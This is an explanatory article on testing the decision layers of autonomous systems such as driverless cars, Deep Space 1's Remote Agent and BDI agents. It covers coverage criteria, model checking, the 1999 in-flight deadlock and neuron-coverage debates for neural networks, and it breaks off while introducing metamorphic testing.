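# Testing the decision processes of AI systems in simulation and live trials, and tracing failures to the layer responsible

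## Identify the layers that make a decision

An AI system that acts in the world, such as a driverless car, a self-directing spacecraft or a software agent built on a language model, usually turns incoming data into action in stages. One part works out what the situation is, another works out what to do, and others start, supervise and carry out the action. Testing the system's decision process means checking these stages as well as the final behaviour, both in simulation and in live trials. When the system fails a test, the tester also has to find the stage responsible.

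Testers do not need to separate a simple device into layers. An anti-lock brake, for example, compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and a tester can try enough readings to be confident in it. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argued in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the US Department of Defense, that testers cannot gain this kind of confidence in more capable systems. There are too many combinations of input, memory, mission and possible action to test even a representative sample, and testers are unlikely to know what distribution to sample from. The study concluded that mission-level results alone cannot establish that such a system decides dependably, so testers also have to examine its internal workings.

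### One decision in four layers

A layer is a part of a system with its own job in producing a decision, whether or not engineers built it as separate software. One example of a decision is how a self-driving car responds when a person steps into the road ahead of it on a city street at night.

The perceptual layer receives camera images, radar returns and point clouds from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It outputs a description of the situation, such as a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, crossing from the left at walking pace. Every item in that description is a small decision. As Sparrow and colleagues point out, the software has to decide whether a reading indicates an object, what kind of object it is, and how many there are. People do this without noticing, so it is easy to forget that a machine can get it wrong.

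The planning layer receives the description and a goal, such as a route to follow. It forecasts where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds and plans a trajectory (a path with a speed at each point) that stops the car before it reaches them. The forecast seems to fit better here than under perception, because a system can locate a person correctly and still be wrong about where the person is going.

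The executive layer receives the plan and a stream of progress reports, and it outputs go-aheads, holds, retries and cancellations. In this case it might break off a lane change already under way and start the braking, or it might suppress the braking because the alarm looks false. This layer is easy to overlook. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic pipeline as perception, localisation (working out where the car is), planning and control, with no executive layer. Something still has to supervise the plan's execution, usually a module with another name.

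The procedural layer consists of controllers and stored routines that turn the chosen action into commands to the brakes, throttle and steering. If it applies the brakes too gently, the car hits a person even though every other layer worked correctly.

### The same work under different names

Real architectures rarely divide into these four layers. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes a three-layer planning system in Boss, the driverless Chevrolet Tahoe that won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a US government competition for robotic vehicles in traffic. Boss's mission planner scores every route to the next checkpoint. The behavioural layer carries out the chosen route and, although it is part of the planning system, performs most of an executive's functions. It determines when to change lanes and whose turn it is at a junction, holds back the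 next motion goal until the way is clear, and handles recovery when something goes wrong. The motion planner generates candidate trajectories, scores each on its closeness to obstacles, its smoothness and its distance from the centre of the lane, and passes the best one to the vehicle controller.

In version 3.0 of Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, each module runs as a separate process and publishes messages that the others read. Perception publishes obstacles, Prediction adds their expected paths, Routing picks the roads, Planning produces the trajectory and Control converts it into commands. Planning gets its obstacles from Prediction, not directly from Perception, so either module could have dropped a pedestrian who is missing from the planner's input. Monitor and Guardian do executive work. Monitor checks the other modules for breakdowns, and when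 it detects one, Guardian cuts off the control commands and stops the car.

These divisions have lasted. *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of driving software, describes Apollo 9.0 in nearly the same terms, and the account of version 10.0 in Autonomous Vehicle International still lists perception, localisation, and planning and control. Set against the four layers, the two designs line up roughly like this:

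| Layer | Receives | Puts out | In Boss | In Apollo 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Sensor data | Objects, their positions and speeds, the car's own location | Perception subsystem | Perception, Localization |
| Planning | That description, a map, a goal | A route or trajectory | Mission planner, motion planner | Prediction, Routing, Planning |
| Executive | The plan, progress and fault reports | Go-aheads, holds, retries, cancellations | Behavioural layer | Monitor, Guardian, some of Planning |
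| Procedural | The chosen action | Brake, throttle and steering commands | Vehicle controller | Control, CanBus |

"Some of Planning" appears in the executive row because Apollo's planner can retry by requesting a new route when the car cannot follow the current one.

### Rules, networks and mixtures

Some layers consist of symbolic branching logic, which means decision rules that people write explicitly as if-then conditions, state machines (lists of modes with conditions for moving between them) or behaviour trees (hierarchies of tasks and checks). Boss, a self-driving car, uses such a rule at four-way stops. The software draws a small polygon reaching three metres back from each stop line, notes when a vehicle's front bumper enters it, and sorts the vehicles by time of arrival. It counts vehicles on the right as having arrived half a second early, so Boss yields to them in a near tie.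 An engineer can read that rule and work out what it will do.

A neural network offers no such text to read. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights that training has set. In driving systems of the modular kind, networks do most of the perceiving, since rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image are very hard to write, while the executive and procedural layers are usually symbolic or conventional control code. Planning can go either way. (Spacecraft software has leaned further towards the symbolic, as in the Remote Agent, with its separate planner, executive and diagnosis components, which Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, describe.)

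The layers can be hard to separate because hand-written code can change a trained model's output before the system acts on it. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, searched the source code of Apollo 5.0 and found 28 trained models, which handle traffic lights, lanes, obstacles and the prediction of trajectories. Some 620,000 lines of code surround these models, and part of that code filters or overrules their outputs. For a traffic light, a network gives probabilities for red, yellow, green and "black". The software picks the most probable colour, but if no probability exceeds 0.5, a hand-written rule records the light as black, meaning unknown. Other code corrects a result using the colour from a moment earlier. In obstacle detection, the software discards any cluster of points whose confidence score is below a threshold set in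 a configuration file. A network could therefore detect a pedestrian with low confidence, and the software could discard the detection because of that one setting. From outside, this would look like a failure of the network, and retraining the network might be the wrong repair.

Apollo and Boss are modular systems, whose parts engineers built separately, defining what passes between them. In an end-to-end system, one trained network maps input to action without separately built modules. It still does perception and planning, but has no built-in boundary between them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cautions that people now use the term for many other systems too. Many systems called end-to-end still produce object lists or maps along the way, and they get the label because training tunes all their parts together for the final driving.

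The choice of design matters a great deal to testers. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told a conference that the company had once preferred explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla moved to an end-to-end design anyway because it found human values too hard to write as code. Its rival Waymo chose a different design. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale on which it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, as Axios noted, and the dispute remains open.

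Waymo's own design falls between the two. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a large model that is trained as a whole and whose components exchange embeddings (lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning). The model also outputs readable objects and road features, and a separate layer on the vehicle checks each trajectory. A tester can inspect the readable outputs, but they may not contain everything that shaped the trajectory, because the model passes embeddings alongside them.

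In a language-model agent, a single network handles both perception and planning. It reads incoming text, such as a user's request or search results, writes the plan and picks the next step. The scaffold, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model, carries out the steps and may retry or halt them. The procedural layer is therefore mostly in the tools, and executive work is split between the model and ordinary code.

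### Faults, errors, failures and the tests that find them

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech often confuses. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In a decision system, then, a fault is a defect in a layer, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the wrong behaviour seen from outside.

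In the night-time street, the fault might be a confidence threshold that an engineer set too high. The error is an object list that omits the pedestrian, and the failure is that the car does not brake. If the pedestrian steps back onto the kerb, the fault and the error remain but no failure follows. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never lead to a failure, so a system can pass its tests and still have many faults. They call a fault the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which is apt because people can observe a failure directly but have to argue for its cause.

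To tell whether anything went wrong, a tester needs an oracle, a way of deciding whether an output or behaviour was correct. For the whole car, this can be as simple as a check that it stopped before reaching the pedestrian. An oracle for the perceptual layer has to include the pedestrian's true position. A simulator can supply this, but after a drive on a real road someone has to measure or label it. Even then, comparing the layer's output with the true position can be awkward because, as Sparrow and colleagues observe, a machine's internal description of the world need not resemble a person's.

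The tester also needs a trace, a time-stamped record of each layer's inputs and outputs during a run. Boss's builders synchronised the clocks of its ten computers, gave two of them large drives for logging, and wrote tools to play the logs back. Without synchronised clocks, a log may not show whether the brake command came before or after the detection.

Tests can be closed-loop, where the system's actions change what it perceives next, or open-loop, where they do not. In an open-loop test, engineers might replay a recorded drive, let the system propose a trajectory at each moment, and measure how far it lies from the human driver's path. Guan and colleagues grant that open-loop tests are easy to run in bulk and to repeat, but these tests cannot show whether a system recovers from its own mistakes, because the replay continues as recorded even if the system would have braked late.

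Closed-loop testing exposes late braking but makes failures harder to diagnose. Shaw and colleagues note that a single driving scenario can call each module hundreds or thousands of times, with every output affecting later sensor readings. A small error in the first second may lead to a collision in the tenth. A pass or fail result for the whole run does not show which calls were correct.

### Stopping for the wrong reason

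A car can stop when there is a person in the road but do so for some other reason, so observing its behaviour is not enough to test its decision process.

Suppose that the perception module of an Apollo 3.0 car crashes as the car approaches a pedestrian. Monitor detects that the module has crashed and Guardian stops the car, gently if the ultrasonic sensor is working and finds no obstacle, and hard if the sensor does not respond. The car stops short of the pedestrian and passes the behavioural test, although nothing in the software registered a person. The run shows that the safety fallback worked, but it is no evidence that the car brakes for pedestrians. If the module were running normally and missed the next pedestrian, Guardian would have no breakdown to react to and the car could drive on.

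Trained networks can produce the same mismatch without a breakdown. Guan and colleagues warn that a jointly trained model may rely heavily on the car's own motion and underuse what the cameras show, and that open-loop scores can reward this. For example, if the human driver in a recording has already begun to brake, the car's falling speed is among the network's inputs. A network that continues the slowdown will then match the human's path closely, whether or not there is a pedestrian in the image. This shortcut would not work on the road, where no human brakes first.

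When a self-driving car fails to stop, any of several layers could be responsible. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. Before investigators had finished, Sparrow and colleagues speculated about explanations that fitted the early reports. The software might have mistaken the person for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged where the person was in relation to the roadway. Either would be a perceptual error. It might have predicted that the person would be out of the way by the time the car arrived, which would be a planning error. Or it might have identified the hazard correctly but left the braking to the human safety driver because false alarms were so common. In that case the executive layer worked as its designers intended, and the design itself was at fault. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and testers can't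 tell from the collision alone which one is correct.

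## Test the branching logic

When a layer consists of written rules, testers can read the rules and design tests around them. They can also measure coverage, which is how much of the logic their tests have run. There are several kinds of coverage, so a claim of 100% means little unless the reader knows which kind was measured.

### Three kinds of coverage for one braking rule

Suppose a car's software brakes if a pedestrian is in the car's path and is either less than 30 metres or less than 3 seconds away. This rule has three conditions, each true or false, so there are eight combinations.

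Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, requires the tests to take every branch at least once. For a single if-then rule, that means one test in which the car brakes and one in which it does not. In the first test, the car is travelling at 5 metres per second and brakes for a pedestrian in the road 20 metres ahead. In the second, the same pedestrian is on the pavement and the car does not brake. These two tests reach 100% branch coverage, but the time condition does not affect the result of either. If a programmer had typed the time comparison backwards, so that it was true when the car was more than 3 seconds away, both tests would still pass.

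Path coverage requires a test for every route through the code from start to finish. Most programming languages check conditions one at a time and stop as soon as the answer is settled. In those languages, the braking rule has four routes: the pedestrian is out of the path; in the path and near; in the path and far, with the car moving fast; or in the path and far, with the car moving slowly. Four tests cover these routes and would expose the backwards comparison.

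Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For each condition, the tester needs a pair of tests that differ in that condition alone and have different outcomes. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | In path? | Under 30 m? | Under 3 s? | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In the road, 20 m ahead, car at 5 m/s | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
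| 2. On the pavement, 20 m ahead, car at 5 m/s | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3. In the road, 40 m ahead, car at 5 m/s | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4. In the road, 40 m ahead, car at 20 m/s | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate the pedestrian's position, tests 1 and 3 the distance, and tests 3 and 4 the time. According to *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025), this strict form needs at least N + 1 tests for N conditions. A looser form, masking MC/DC, lets other conditions change too if they cannot affect the outcome. It needs at least 2√N tests, rounded up, so the minimum for a rule with 16 conditions falls from 17 tests to 8. The GNU compiler has been able to measure the looser form since 2024.

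Safety-critical software in commercial airliners must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) reports a survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst) gives people who have to judge claims of MC/DC a five-step check that needs no coverage tool.

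For one rule, path coverage and MC/DC need the same four tests, but path coverage needs far more when rules run in sequence. Ten rules like this in a row, each with its own inputs, have 4¹⁰ paths, or just over a million. MC/DC might still need only four tests, because each test can exercise all ten rules at once. However, those four tests could easily miss a fault that appears only when the third rule fires and the eighth does not.

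No kind of coverage shows that a rule is correct. If the 30-metre threshold should have been 45 metres, the four tests would still achieve full coverage, and only a test oracle that defines a safe distance independently of the code would reveal the mistake. Coverage also can't reveal a missing rule, because a missing rule has no branches to cover.

Real planners are also much harder to cover. *SafePlanner* (2026) presents a tool that tests Apollo's planner with generated driving scenarios. Its tests reached 83.63% of the functions in the parts they targeted, but only 63.22% decision coverage. The researchers had already excluded unreachable code, code that runs only after a configuration change, and scenarios outside their scope. They attributed the gap mostly to edge cases and parameter settings rather than a lack of variety in the scenarios. That may be a fair defence of the tool, but it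 leaves edge cases untested, and those are where the planner's rules are most likely to be wrong.

When a rule fails a test, the tester needs to know which part went wrong. *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three cases: the event that should trigger the rule never occurs, the event occurs but the rule's preconditions do not hold, or the event occurs and the preconditions hold but the resulting actions are wrong. The paper applies this to a simulation of how civilians behave in a bushfire and reports requirements that the simulation did not meet. If the braking rule's trigger never occurred, the tester would check the perceptual layer and look for a badly built scenario before rewriting the rule.

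### Retrying a failed plan multiplies the paths

Rules in the executive layer often specify what to do when a plan fails, which enormously increases the number of possible paths. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculated this growth for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which work from a library of human-written plans. Each plan specifies its goal, when it applies and the steps to take. In one example, an agent has to get home. It can take the train if one is due, cycle if it has a bicycle and there is no rain, or catch the bus. If it walks to the station and the trains are late, that plan fails and the agent tries another. The goal fails only when no applicable plan is left.

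Winikoff and Cranefield arranged the goals and plans in a tree. A goal succeeds if any one of its plans succeeds, and a plan succeeds only if all of its sub-goals do. Suppose each goal has two plans, and each plan can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways. Without retries, the goal can succeed in 2*s* ways and fail in 2*f* ways. With retries, it can succeed in 2*s* + 2*fs* ways, because either the first plan works, or it fails in one of *f* ways and the other plan works. It can fail in 2*f*² ways, because both plans have to fail, in either order.

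These counts then feed into the plans one level up. With two sub-goals in every plan above the bottom level, and single actions before, between and after them, their formulas give these numbers:

| Levels of goals | Actions in the tree | Paths without retries | Paths with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 succeed, 2 fail | 4 succeed, 2 fail |
| 2 | 14 | 8 succeed, 26 fail | 1,024 succeed, 1,922 fail |
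| 3 | 62 | 128 succeed, 614 fail | 6.33 trillion succeed, 18.2 trillion fail |

A tester who ran a thousand tests a second would need nearly 800 years to cover the paths in the bottom right-hand corner.

This tree is artificially regular, so Winikoff and Cranefield also examined a business workflow with 57 goals that Daimler had built with BDI agents. Retries raised the number of successful paths from 294,912 to between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰, depending on how many actions they assumed in each plan.

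Removing the retries would be a poor remedy, because they make the agent dependable as well as hard to test. Suppose each action has a 5% chance of failing, in a three-level tree with three plans for each goal and three sub-goals in each plan. The top goal then fails 72% of the time without retries and 0.81% of the time with them. The low failure rate also makes testing harder, because ordinary runs rarely reach the failing paths, even though these outnumber the successful ones.

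Whether every path needs testing is debatable. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, calculated that the same 62-action tree needs only 141 tests for branch coverage, which is feasible. But software testers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum, and there is good reason to test an agent further, because what it has already done can affect what happens next. An agent that turns to the bus after walking to the station is in a different place from one that chose the bus at the start, so the same plan could work for one and fail for the other. The 141 tests would run every branch but sample very few of these histories.

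Winikoff and Cranefield left parallel execution out of their analysis, so even the trillions are too low for many real executives, which often run several threads (sequences of instructions that take turns on a processor). Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and in ordinary testing, testers don't control which order occurs.

### Search every state of a model

Model checking examines all the orders. An engineer writes a simplified version of the program, called the model, and a property that should always hold, such as "a task releases all its locks before it ends". A state of the model consists of the value of every variable and the point each thread has reached. From the starting state, the model checker takes every possible next step, records each new state, and continues until it finds no more. If a state or sequence of states breaks the property, the checker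 prints the steps that led there. This can be far quicker than running every path, because many paths pass through the same state and the checker needs to explore from it only once.

The engineer has to simplify the model to keep the number of states manageable. For example, a counter that rises without limit creates infinitely many states, so the engineer might make it return to 0 after 2. After three events, that counter shows the same number as before, so the model could contain an error that the program does not have. Leaving out a variable or a thread can have the opposite effect and remove an error that the program does have. A clean result is therefore a proof about the model but only evidence about the program, unless someone also proves that the simplification preserves errors.

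### The Remote Agent on the ground

NASA used both ordinary testing and model checking on the Remote Agent, the software that took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in May 1999. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes its three main components. The Planner/Scheduler turned goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, into a timed set of tasks. The Smart Executive broke the tasks down into commands, ran them in parallel and responded when something went wrong. Livingstone, the diagnosis component, compared the commands and sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to determine the spacecraft's state, and suggested repairs. These components correspond roughly to the planning, executive and perceptual layers, while the spacecraft's ordinary flight software did the procedural work.

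In April and May 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center analysed part of the executive with a model checker called SPIN. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that building the model took about 12 person-weeks. They reduced roughly 3,000 lines of Lisp code to a 500-line model of the executive's lock table, where a task reserves a condition it needs, such as the camera being on, so that no other task can interfere. The model included only a few tasks and conditions. The group made most of its simplifications informally and acknowledged that some errors might have disappeared in the process. SPIN then explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in each version of the model, taking at most 20 seconds.

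The analysis found five errors, all of which were also in the Lisp code. In one, an interruption at the wrong moment could end a task before it released its lock. Three others could leave tasks running after a condition they relied on no longer held, and the last was a harmless inefficiency.

One of the three errors that left tasks running was in a background thread that checked the lock table and went to sleep if nothing had changed. If a change came between the check and the sleep, the thread slept anyway and missed it. The group suggested putting both steps inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt.

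Meanwhile, the Remote Agent's own team relied on conventional tests. Realistic testbeds were scarce and slow, and ten tests on one of them took four weeks. The team therefore ran most tests on crude simulators and saved the realistic equipment for a few, as these figures from Bernard and colleagues show:

| Testbed | Fidelity | Speed | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX workstations | Lowest | 35 times real time | 269, planner only, repeated for 6 releases |
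| Babybed | Very low | 7 times real time | Over 300, repeated for 6 releases |
| Radbed | Low | Real time | Shared the Babybed's test suites |
| Papabed | Medium | Real time | 10, run once |
| Hotbench | High | Real time | 10, repeated for 2 releases |
| DS1 Testbed | High, with spare flight hardware | Real time | 2, on the final release |

The team argued that results from the crude simulators would carry over because the Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of message with the flight software on every testbed. This argument is reasonable for decisions that depend on what the messages contain, but much weaker for the order in which threads run, which depends on the operating system and whatever else the computer is doing.

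The planner's tests had a comparable gap. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team chose test cases so that every pair of parameter values appeared together at least once. These tests found many bugs but could not reliably detect a problem that depended on three values at once: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation window, and the length of a turn. The team also assumed in its tests that turns took at most 20 minutes, when some took over an hour.

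Late in the project, the team tried another method, identifying 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change and running 88 tests at, near or between them. Testing every second of the two-day scenario would have required 172,800 tests. The team found two new bugs, and the results indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5% of possible starting moments.

The total number of bugs the ground tests found is unclear. Havelund and colleagues give 100 to 200 over 18 months, while Nayak and colleagues give more than 800 in six months. They may have counted different things, since developers fixed many bugs without filing a report. Either way, a large number of repaired bugs is weak evidence of how many remain.

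### Twenty hours into the flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 am Pacific time on 17 May 1999. It made a plan, photographed asteroids for navigation, replanned after a simulated camera fault, and started the ion engine. Around 7:00 the next morning, controllers realised that it had not switched the engine off as expected.

Telemetry showed that the plan had stopped advancing, although the spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were working normally. The executive still accepted low-level commands, which the team used to gather more information before ending the run. By late afternoon they had traced the problem to a missing critical section in the executive's plan-execution code.

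The code had two threads that depended on signals from each other. Before going to sleep, a thread was supposed to check whether a signal had arrived while it was busy. Calling the threads A and B, the deadlock happens like this:

1. A compares the number of signals B has sent with the number A last recorded. They match, so A's next instruction is to sleep until B signals.
2. Before A carries out that instruction, the processor switches to B.
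3. B sends its signal. This raises the count and would wake A if A were asleep, but A is not asleep yet.
4. B goes to sleep until A signals.
5. The processor switches back to A, which goes to sleep without checking the count again.
6. A is now waiting for a signal that B has already sent, and B is waiting for a signal that A can send only after waking up. Neither thread runs again.

A critical section around the comparison and the sleep would have prevented this. B could then have signalled only before the comparison or after A was asleep. In the first case, the counts would have differed and A would have stayed awake. In the second, the signal would have woken A.

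The fault was the missing critical section, the error was the two sleeping threads, and the failure was that the engine stayed on. The Ames group had found the same fault in the lock-table code in 1997, but had not checked this part of the executive because programmers wrote it after the analysis ended.

Full MC/DC would not have exposed the fault either. The comparison has a single condition, which ordinary runs make both true and false. The deadlock also requires another thread to run between two particular instructions, and coverage measures do not record that.

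After the flight, the Ames group tested whether its methods could have found the fault. It received the source code on the Friday, without being told where the problem was. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines and passed them to colleagues without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning, the colleagues had built a model in which the checker found the deadlock.

This was quick work, but it did not test model checking alone. The group already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and executive processes, and members recognised the pattern from 1997. People found the suspicious code, and the model checker showed that it could deadlock.

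### What 300 clean hours could rule out

Before the flight, the deadlock had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's flight testbed, according to Havelund and colleagues. That much testing rules out little, even for a two-day experiment, as a short calculation shows.

If failures occur at random at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the probability of no failure in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). This probability equals 5% when *r* is 2.996/*n*, and any higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. By this calculation, known as the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* hours without a failure is about 3/*n* per hour.

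For 300 hours, the bound is 0.01 failures per hour. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a 20-hour flight is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. The true risk may have been far smaller, but the failure-free hours alone could not rule out a risk that large. To lower the bound for a 20-hour flight to 1%, the team would have needed about 6,000 failure-free hours, or roughly eight months of continuous running on a testbed that could not go faster than real time.

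The 18% figure also favors the tests, because it assumes that the flight had the same conditions as the tests. Havelund and colleagues write that the testers had not anticipated the conditions that led to the deadlock. On the ground, the two threads had raced each other thousands of times without deadlocking. The deadlock in flight could have been bad luck, but a difference in timing between the spacecraft and the testbeds seems at least as likely.

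NASA then had to decide whether to fly the software again. The team wrote a patch and designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of objectives. The Deep Space 1 project accepted the scenario but declined the patch, which had not been tested enough. It also judged from experience on the ground that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

It was sensible to be cautious about a new patch, but the deadlock in flight was a reason to doubt the ground experience. One deadlock in 20 hours of flight implies about a 26% chance of another in six hours, although an estimate from a single event is very rough. The team prepared a procedure in case the deadlock recurred. The Friday run finished without one, and the experiment met all its objectives despite an unrelated problem with a missing sensor message.

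Bernard and colleagues had concentrated their tests on the Remote Agent's descriptions of the spacecraft, exercising the general-purpose code underneath only as a side effect. They therefore recommended formal methods for that code. The work is expensive, but many missions could use the same code and share the cost.

### Behaviour trees and driving planners

Translating the executive by hand was the most laborious part of the 1997 analysis. Software can now do some of this work for behaviour trees. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) cites several such tools, including one that translates the trees into Fiacre, a language for formal models. Automatic translation avoids copying mistakes, but someone still has to decide how to represent the robot's surroundings.

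Other tools use models to choose tests for the real software. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, describes a method that can generate models from behaviour trees and create placeholders for components the software depends on. In another method, testers draw the robot's world as a graph, select routes that cover it, and then group the possible inputs to get specific values for each test. This kind of coverage measures the situations a robot has met, so it can include situations nobody wrote code for.

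In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) focus their tests of driving planners on the moment when a car switches from approaching cautiously to going ahead, such as when it joins a busier road. They calculate the positions and speeds at which the car only just has a safe course of action. The Remote Agent team used boundary moments in a similar way.

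In four open-source driving systems, including Apollo, their tests revealed accidents, software failures and traffic violations that would have been hard to find with random simulation. They also argue that a system that passes the most critical cases will pass the easier ones. That depends on the planner behaving consistently in both, and a rule that applies only in easy cases could cause the system to fail one of them.

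Li and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to verify a whole driving system from a model. The systems and their surroundings are too complex, and the systems contain neural networks that engineers have to treat as black boxes. Engineers can still use model checking on a rule-based executive alone if they replace the network with a stand-in that can output anything the network might.

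## Test the neural networks

A stand-in for the network that can output anything shows whether the surrounding rules handle wrong outputs, but not how often the real network is wrong. Testers have to run the real network to measure that, and code coverage barely helps them choose the tests.

The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results. It follows the same steps for every input, whether an image shows a pedestrian or an empty road. The decision depends on the weights, so running every line of code doesn't mean the network's decisions have been well tested. *DeepXplore* (2017), the paper that introduced coverage for neural networks, demonstrated this on 15 networks, including three that steer cars. Ten randomly picked inputs were enough to run every line of code in each network.

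### Count neurons instead of branches

Each neuron in a network adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. The most common kind, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is therefore either on or off, like a branch in a program.

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. In *DeepXplore*, the ten inputs that covered all of the steering networks' code activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of the networks' neurons at a threshold of 0.75. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which coverage falls from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75. Later measures divide each neuron's range into sections and count how many the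 tests reach, or compare neuron outputs with those that the training data produced.

*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) adapts modified condition/decision coverage to neural networks. In this scheme, each neuron is a decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. The closest equivalent to the original criterion, sign-sign coverage, requires two tests for every connected pair of neurons. Between the two tests, the earlier neuron must switch on or off, no other neuron in its layer may switch, and the later neuron must switch too.

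In one of their examples, three neurons, here called A, B and C, feed a fourth, D. The sum for D is 2A − 7B + C, where each letter stands for that neuron's output. The table gives each neuron's sum before the ReLU turns negative values into zero. A sum of exactly 0 counts as on.

| Neuron | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 (on) | −1 (off) |
| B | 0 (on) | 2 (on) |
| C | −0.1 (off) | −1 (off) |
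| D | 0.8 (on) | −14 (off) |

Of the first three neurons, only A switches, and D switches too, so these two inputs cover the pair A and D. But losing A's contribution would only have lowered D from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. B lowered D to −14, although B was on for both inputs. A neuron's value can change by any amount while it stays on, unlike a condition in a written rule, which hasn't changed if it is still true. Sign-sign coverage can therefore attribute a change to the wrong neuron. Sun and colleagues' other three criteria also take into account how far values move.

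### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

The earliest evidence was already mixed. In one experiment in *DeepXplore*, rewarding the search for coverage as well as failures raised coverage from 69.4% to 70.6% and made the failing inputs more varied, but reduced their number from 871 to 776. The paper argued that variety mattered more, since many failing inputs can have the same cause.

Critics then questioned whether coverage had contributed to finding failures at all. Many studies had used adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to change the network's answer. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the failures credited to high coverage probably came from deliberately searching for such inputs. A year later, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites for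 eight networks while pushing coverage up. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

Researchers responded with more elaborate measures, which are now disputed too. NeuraL Coverage (NLC), presented in 2023, measures how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that this value can fall when testers add tests. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 in two tests, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, although the larger suite still contains the original tests. NLC's developers therefore ignore any test that lowers the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests.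 In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reordering a suite lowered its coverage by up to 10.42%.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several coverage criteria on five language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so the criteria were mostly responding to novelty. Using coverage to guide the search produced slightly more adversarial examples (4.56% more according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction). Coverage did better as a measure of variety, tracking it in 26 of 33 configurations by one definition and 30 by another.

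Neuron coverage is therefore a rough sign that a test set is varied, and weak evidence that the set would expose failures. It is less clear whether coverage helps with ordinary inputs, because much of the evidence comes from adversarial ones. Kim and colleagues object to using adversarial inputs as the standard, since a test suite made up only of edge cases could find many failures and still leave most normal situations untested.

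### Compare outputs when nobody knows the right answer

Coverage also doesn't provide an oracle, which is a way to determine whether an output is correct. Testing a steering network, for example, still requires knowing the right angle for every image. Metamorphic testing avoids this requirement by changing an input in a known way that should leave the output the same or change it predictably, then comparing the two outputs.

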